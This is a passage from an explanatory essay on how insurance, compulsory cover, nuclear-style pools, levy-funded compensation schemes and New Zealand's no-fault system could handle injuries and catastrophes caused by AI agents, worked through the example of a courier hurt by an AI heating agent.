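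Trout tries to settle the dispute by asking when the benefits of insurers' involvement outweigh the harm from moral hazard. Insurers can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they couldn't pay for a disaster, expect a government bailout or are overconfident. They add less where a product often hurts its own customers, because those customers already punish the company. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hit people outside the market. The courier is also outside the market, but Trout sees less potential for insurers to help with modest losses like one broken hip.

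Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would benefit from more AI insurance but did not fund the research. The framework is still useful because it also explains why insurance often fails.

### One fault in a thousand buildings

Insurers can predict their total losses when they cover many separate risks. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a fall that costs $200,000. Their insurer expects ten falls a year, costing $2 million in total. If the falls are independent, it will almost never see more than 20 in a year, so a reserve of a few million dollars is enough.

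Suppose instead that all the deployers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that one faulty update causes a fall at every one of them. The expected loss is still $2 million a year, but the insurer would owe $200 million in the year of the faulty update, which is 100 years of premiums at $2 million a year.

The insurer could limit how many customers of one model it covers, which might help safety by giving deployers a reason to use different models. The insurer could also pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but they face the same problem if their other clients cover the same model.

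Limited data makes this worse because an insurer may not know which kind of risk it is covering. A few winters without many claims are consistent with either kind. Past claims are also of little use once the developer has replaced the model. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to report on risks and safeguards, which may help insurers. However, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law limits its financial penalties to $1 million.

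### What insurers will cover

Many businesses buy general liability insurance without thinking about AI, and those policies may cover an accident caused by an AI agent unless they exclude it. Insurers have begun to add such exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. If the heating agent ran on a language model, a deployer whose policy contained this exclusion might have no cover for the courier's hip injury.

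W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. Almost every company now uses AI somewhere, so a customer that accepted this wording could end up arguing with its insurer over claims that had little to do with AI.

Correlated losses explain some of this caution. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company that used an AI agent, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one provider's mistake.

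The largest developers also have trouble buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. $300 million would cover only 3% of a $10 billion accident. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can help a company set money aside for losses, but if it has no other customers and no outside reinsurer, it transfers no risk to anyone else and gives no outsider a reason to check the company's precautions.

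Other firms see AI risks as an opportunity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that cover for AI agents and cybersecurity will grow, while traditional markets such as car insurance may shrink. An AIUC employee, writing on the Institute's blog, names AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups competing to price or insure AI risks.

Insurance policies differ in what triggers a payment. In April 2025 Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London launched cover for companies sued over an AI tool's mistakes. It pays only if the tool performed worse than the insurer expected after assessing it. This makes the risk easier to price because the insurer can compare the tool's performance with a test result. But the heating agent in the case where everyone was careful might have been working as well as it did in testing, so the policy might not pay even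 if the law required the deployer to.

AIUC combines insurance with a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability. It resembles the private insurer Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, which sets safety rules and can check whether customers follow them. Its effect on accidents will depend on whether AIUC charges more for agents that perform badly or refuses to cover them. A certificate that nearly every agent could earn would mostly help companies sell their agents.

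### Compulsory cover

Many countries require drivers to insure against injuries they cause to others, and legislators could require the same of companies that run AI agents. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, backed by compulsory insurance. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or physical injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. If the heating agent counted as high-risk, the courier would recover the full $200,000 in the case where everyone was careful. The European Commission never included these provisions in a legislative proposal.

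Compulsory insurance can also correct the judgment-proof problem, at least in theory. The developer with $1 billion to lose refused a $3 million safeguard that halved a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident. If it had to insure the whole $10 billion, an accurate premium would be at least $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

That result depends on an insurer that can pay $10 billion and can tell whether the safeguard works. If the insurer couldn't tell and charged every developer $8 million, adopting the safeguard wouldn't lower a developer's premium. Requiring cover that nobody sells would amount to banning the model's release. Some people would welcome a ban for the most dangerous models, but legislators should decide that openly rather than let it depend on which risks insurers are willing to cover.

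Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry insurance with low coverage limits. This would make them insure routine accidents, where insurers can do least to improve safety, and leave disasters uninsured. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covered only its owner.

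Members of a mutual have good reason to inspect one another, because each pays for the others' accidents. A mutual also avoids having insurers compete to offer the cheapest cover with the fewest questions. The danger is that a handful of developers would write their own rules. They could agree on lax standards, or on standards that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet, so a public regulator would have to supervise the mutual.

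Many American states forbid insurance for punitive damages, because a wrongdoer whose insurer pays them is not punished. So the developer in the example of Weil's proposal might have to pay the $180 million award alone. The award would still deter the developer, but the insurer would have no financial stake in preventing the near-catastrophe that led to it.

### The nuclear model

American nuclear power plants already combine compulsory insurance with a pool shared by competing operators. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for a reactor, so the government promised another $500 million. The operators' pool has since replaced the government's share.

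| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all the reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody has promised to pay | Congress must consider what to do |

Operators pay their second-layer share in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year. The scheme also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out which company caused the accident. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they took reasonable care.

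An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting this model to AI. Developers alone would be liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, whether or not they had been careless. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it.

A pool would make large sums available, but it would weaken each member's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose ten developers join a pool, and each buys $500 million of insurance and promises up to $1 billion more if any of them has an accident. After a $10 billion accident, the responsible developer's insurer pays $500 million and the ten developers pay $950 million each.

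The $3 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the developer would save only $725,000: $250,000 in premiums and $475,000 in expected payments to the pool. It would therefore not buy the safeguard voluntarily. The other nine developers would together save $4.275 million, so they have good reason to insist on it. The pool therefore works only if its members can inspect one another and impose conditions.

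Nuclear operators do inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares lessons from mistakes. They did this partly because they feared another accident would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, though the pool may also have encouraged it. Reactors change slowly and have a federal safety regulator, whereas AI developers compete to release new models every few months and may not want to show one another how those models work.

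The Price-Anderson Act provides less protection than its reputation suggests. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the plant would cost ¥13.5 trillion, then about $120 billion. That is more than seven times the Act's liability limit. Operators owe nothing above that limit, which weakens deterrence in the same way as the judgment-proof problem and leaves the government, the victims or both to bear the rest of the loss.

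Supporters of corrective justice would find such a limit hard to accept if the operator was careless, because each victim is still owed full repair. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* suggests that a shortage of money for compensation can matter for reasons other than efficiency. Fairness among victims might be one. If the first victims to reach court emptied the fund, later victims of the same wrong would get nothing, so a scheme with a limit needs a rule for dividing the money.

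### A fund for AI injuries

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for injuries caused by uninsured robots, and limited liability for manufacturers and users who paid into a fund. By 2020, however, it had said that a publicly funded scheme was not the right way to fill gaps in insurance.

A charge on the activity that creates the risk can finance a fund without public money. The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines since the 1980s, and claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents finances the payments. An AI fund could charge deployers for each building or each hour in which an agent runs, and pay the courier in the case where everyone was careful.

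Such a levy would discourage excessive use of AI agents but do less to make deployers careful. If every deployer paid the same rate, a deployer that prevented a fall costing $200,000 would receive only a small share of the saving. The fund could charge deployers with worse records more, but serious accidents are rare, so one unlucky winter could make a careful company look dangerous. Basing the levy on precautions the fund could check would work better, but the fund would then have to do the same work that insurers find difficult.

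The fund would also have to decide what counts as an AI injury. Henderson's objection to special liability rules for AI applies here too, since a courier who slipped outside a building with a human caretaker would get nothing. The levy comes from people who profit from AI agents, which explains why they should pay but is a less convincing reason to turn that courier away.

### New Zealand's answer

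New Zealand avoids drawing that boundary by covering accidents in general. In 1967 a royal commission criticised claims for damages as a lottery that cost too much to run, and doubted that they made people careful. A public scheme replaced such claims for personal injury in 1974, and according to *My Body I* no other country has made this change.

The scheme pays for treatment and, for people who can't work, 80% of lost earnings up to a limit. Suppose $120,000 of the courier's loss is medical bills and $80,000 is wages. The courier would receive roughly $184,000 whether the developer had ignored a warning, everyone had been careful or three companies had each made a small mistake, so nobody would need to obtain the testers' report.

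If the fall happened at work, levies on employers and self-employed people would fund the compensation. The courier's industry would therefore help to pay, while the AI developer would pay only its ordinary levy, or nothing if it had no business in New Zealand. The scheme spreads the loss well but gives the developer almost no reason to prevent similar accidents.

Other institutions have to give companies a reason to take care. Regulators can prosecute companies for unsafe work, and New Zealand's courts can still award exemplary damages, a form of punitive damages, against someone who knowingly ran a serious risk. That might include the managers who read the testers' report, but not a company that was merely careless. Some American studies found more road deaths under no-fault motor insurance, which is a reason to worry about the lost deterrence, but other studies conflict with them and New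 Zealand's scheme is much broader.

Coleman argues that because New Zealand pays accident costs collectively, injurers there have no moral duty of repair, though they may still owe an apology. Institutions can change what a moral duty requires, as in his example of a town where 1,000 people have a duty to help 100 neighbours after a hurricane. If the town sets up a shelter fund and asks each of the 1,000 for $300, someone who instead gives $300 directly to one homeless person hasn't done their part.

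The comparison shows that a fund can change how people perform a duty, but it less clearly shows that a fund can cancel one. Everyone in the town still pays $300, whereas in New Zealand the developer that broke the courier's hip may pay nothing. It seems more natural to say that the public has paid the developer's debt than that the debt never existed.

New Zealand's scheme would also not pay for the shop's lost order records or Hugging Face's costs, because it covers only personal injury. Those victims would still need a lawsuit or their own insurance.

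### Who pays when everyone was careful

The schemes differ most clearly in the all-careful case.

| Arrangement | Who pays the courier | Who finally bears the cost | Effect on care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence with liability insurance | Nobody | The courier | Companies have reason to meet the legal standard but not exceed it |
| Negligence with the courier's own insurance | The courier's insurer | People who buy that insurance | The same |
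| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The liable company's insurer | Insured companies and their customers | Strong if premiums reflect precautions |
| A nuclear-style pool for catastrophes | Nobody, because the loss is too small | The courier | Little, unless a precaution also prevents catastrophes |
| An AI fund with a flat levy | The fund | Deployers and their customers | Weak, though they may use fewer agents |
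| New Zealand's scheme | The public scheme | Employers and self-employed people, for a fall at work | Almost none |

Legislators could combine some of these approaches. A fund could pay the courier within weeks, without waiting for the testers' report. It could then sue any company that turned out to have been careless, so the company at fault would still have to pay. The fund would also have lawyers, money and records of similar accidents, so it might find a pattern that one injured person could not.

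Subrogation already lets health insurers recover what they paid from whoever is liable for an injury, but they may not bother over a single broken hip. A public fund could have a duty to investigate. Supporters of corrective justice would have to accept that the fund, not the courier, would decide whether to pursue the developer. The courier could keep a right to sue for anything the fund hadn't paid, but that would bring back some of the legal costs the fund was meant to save.
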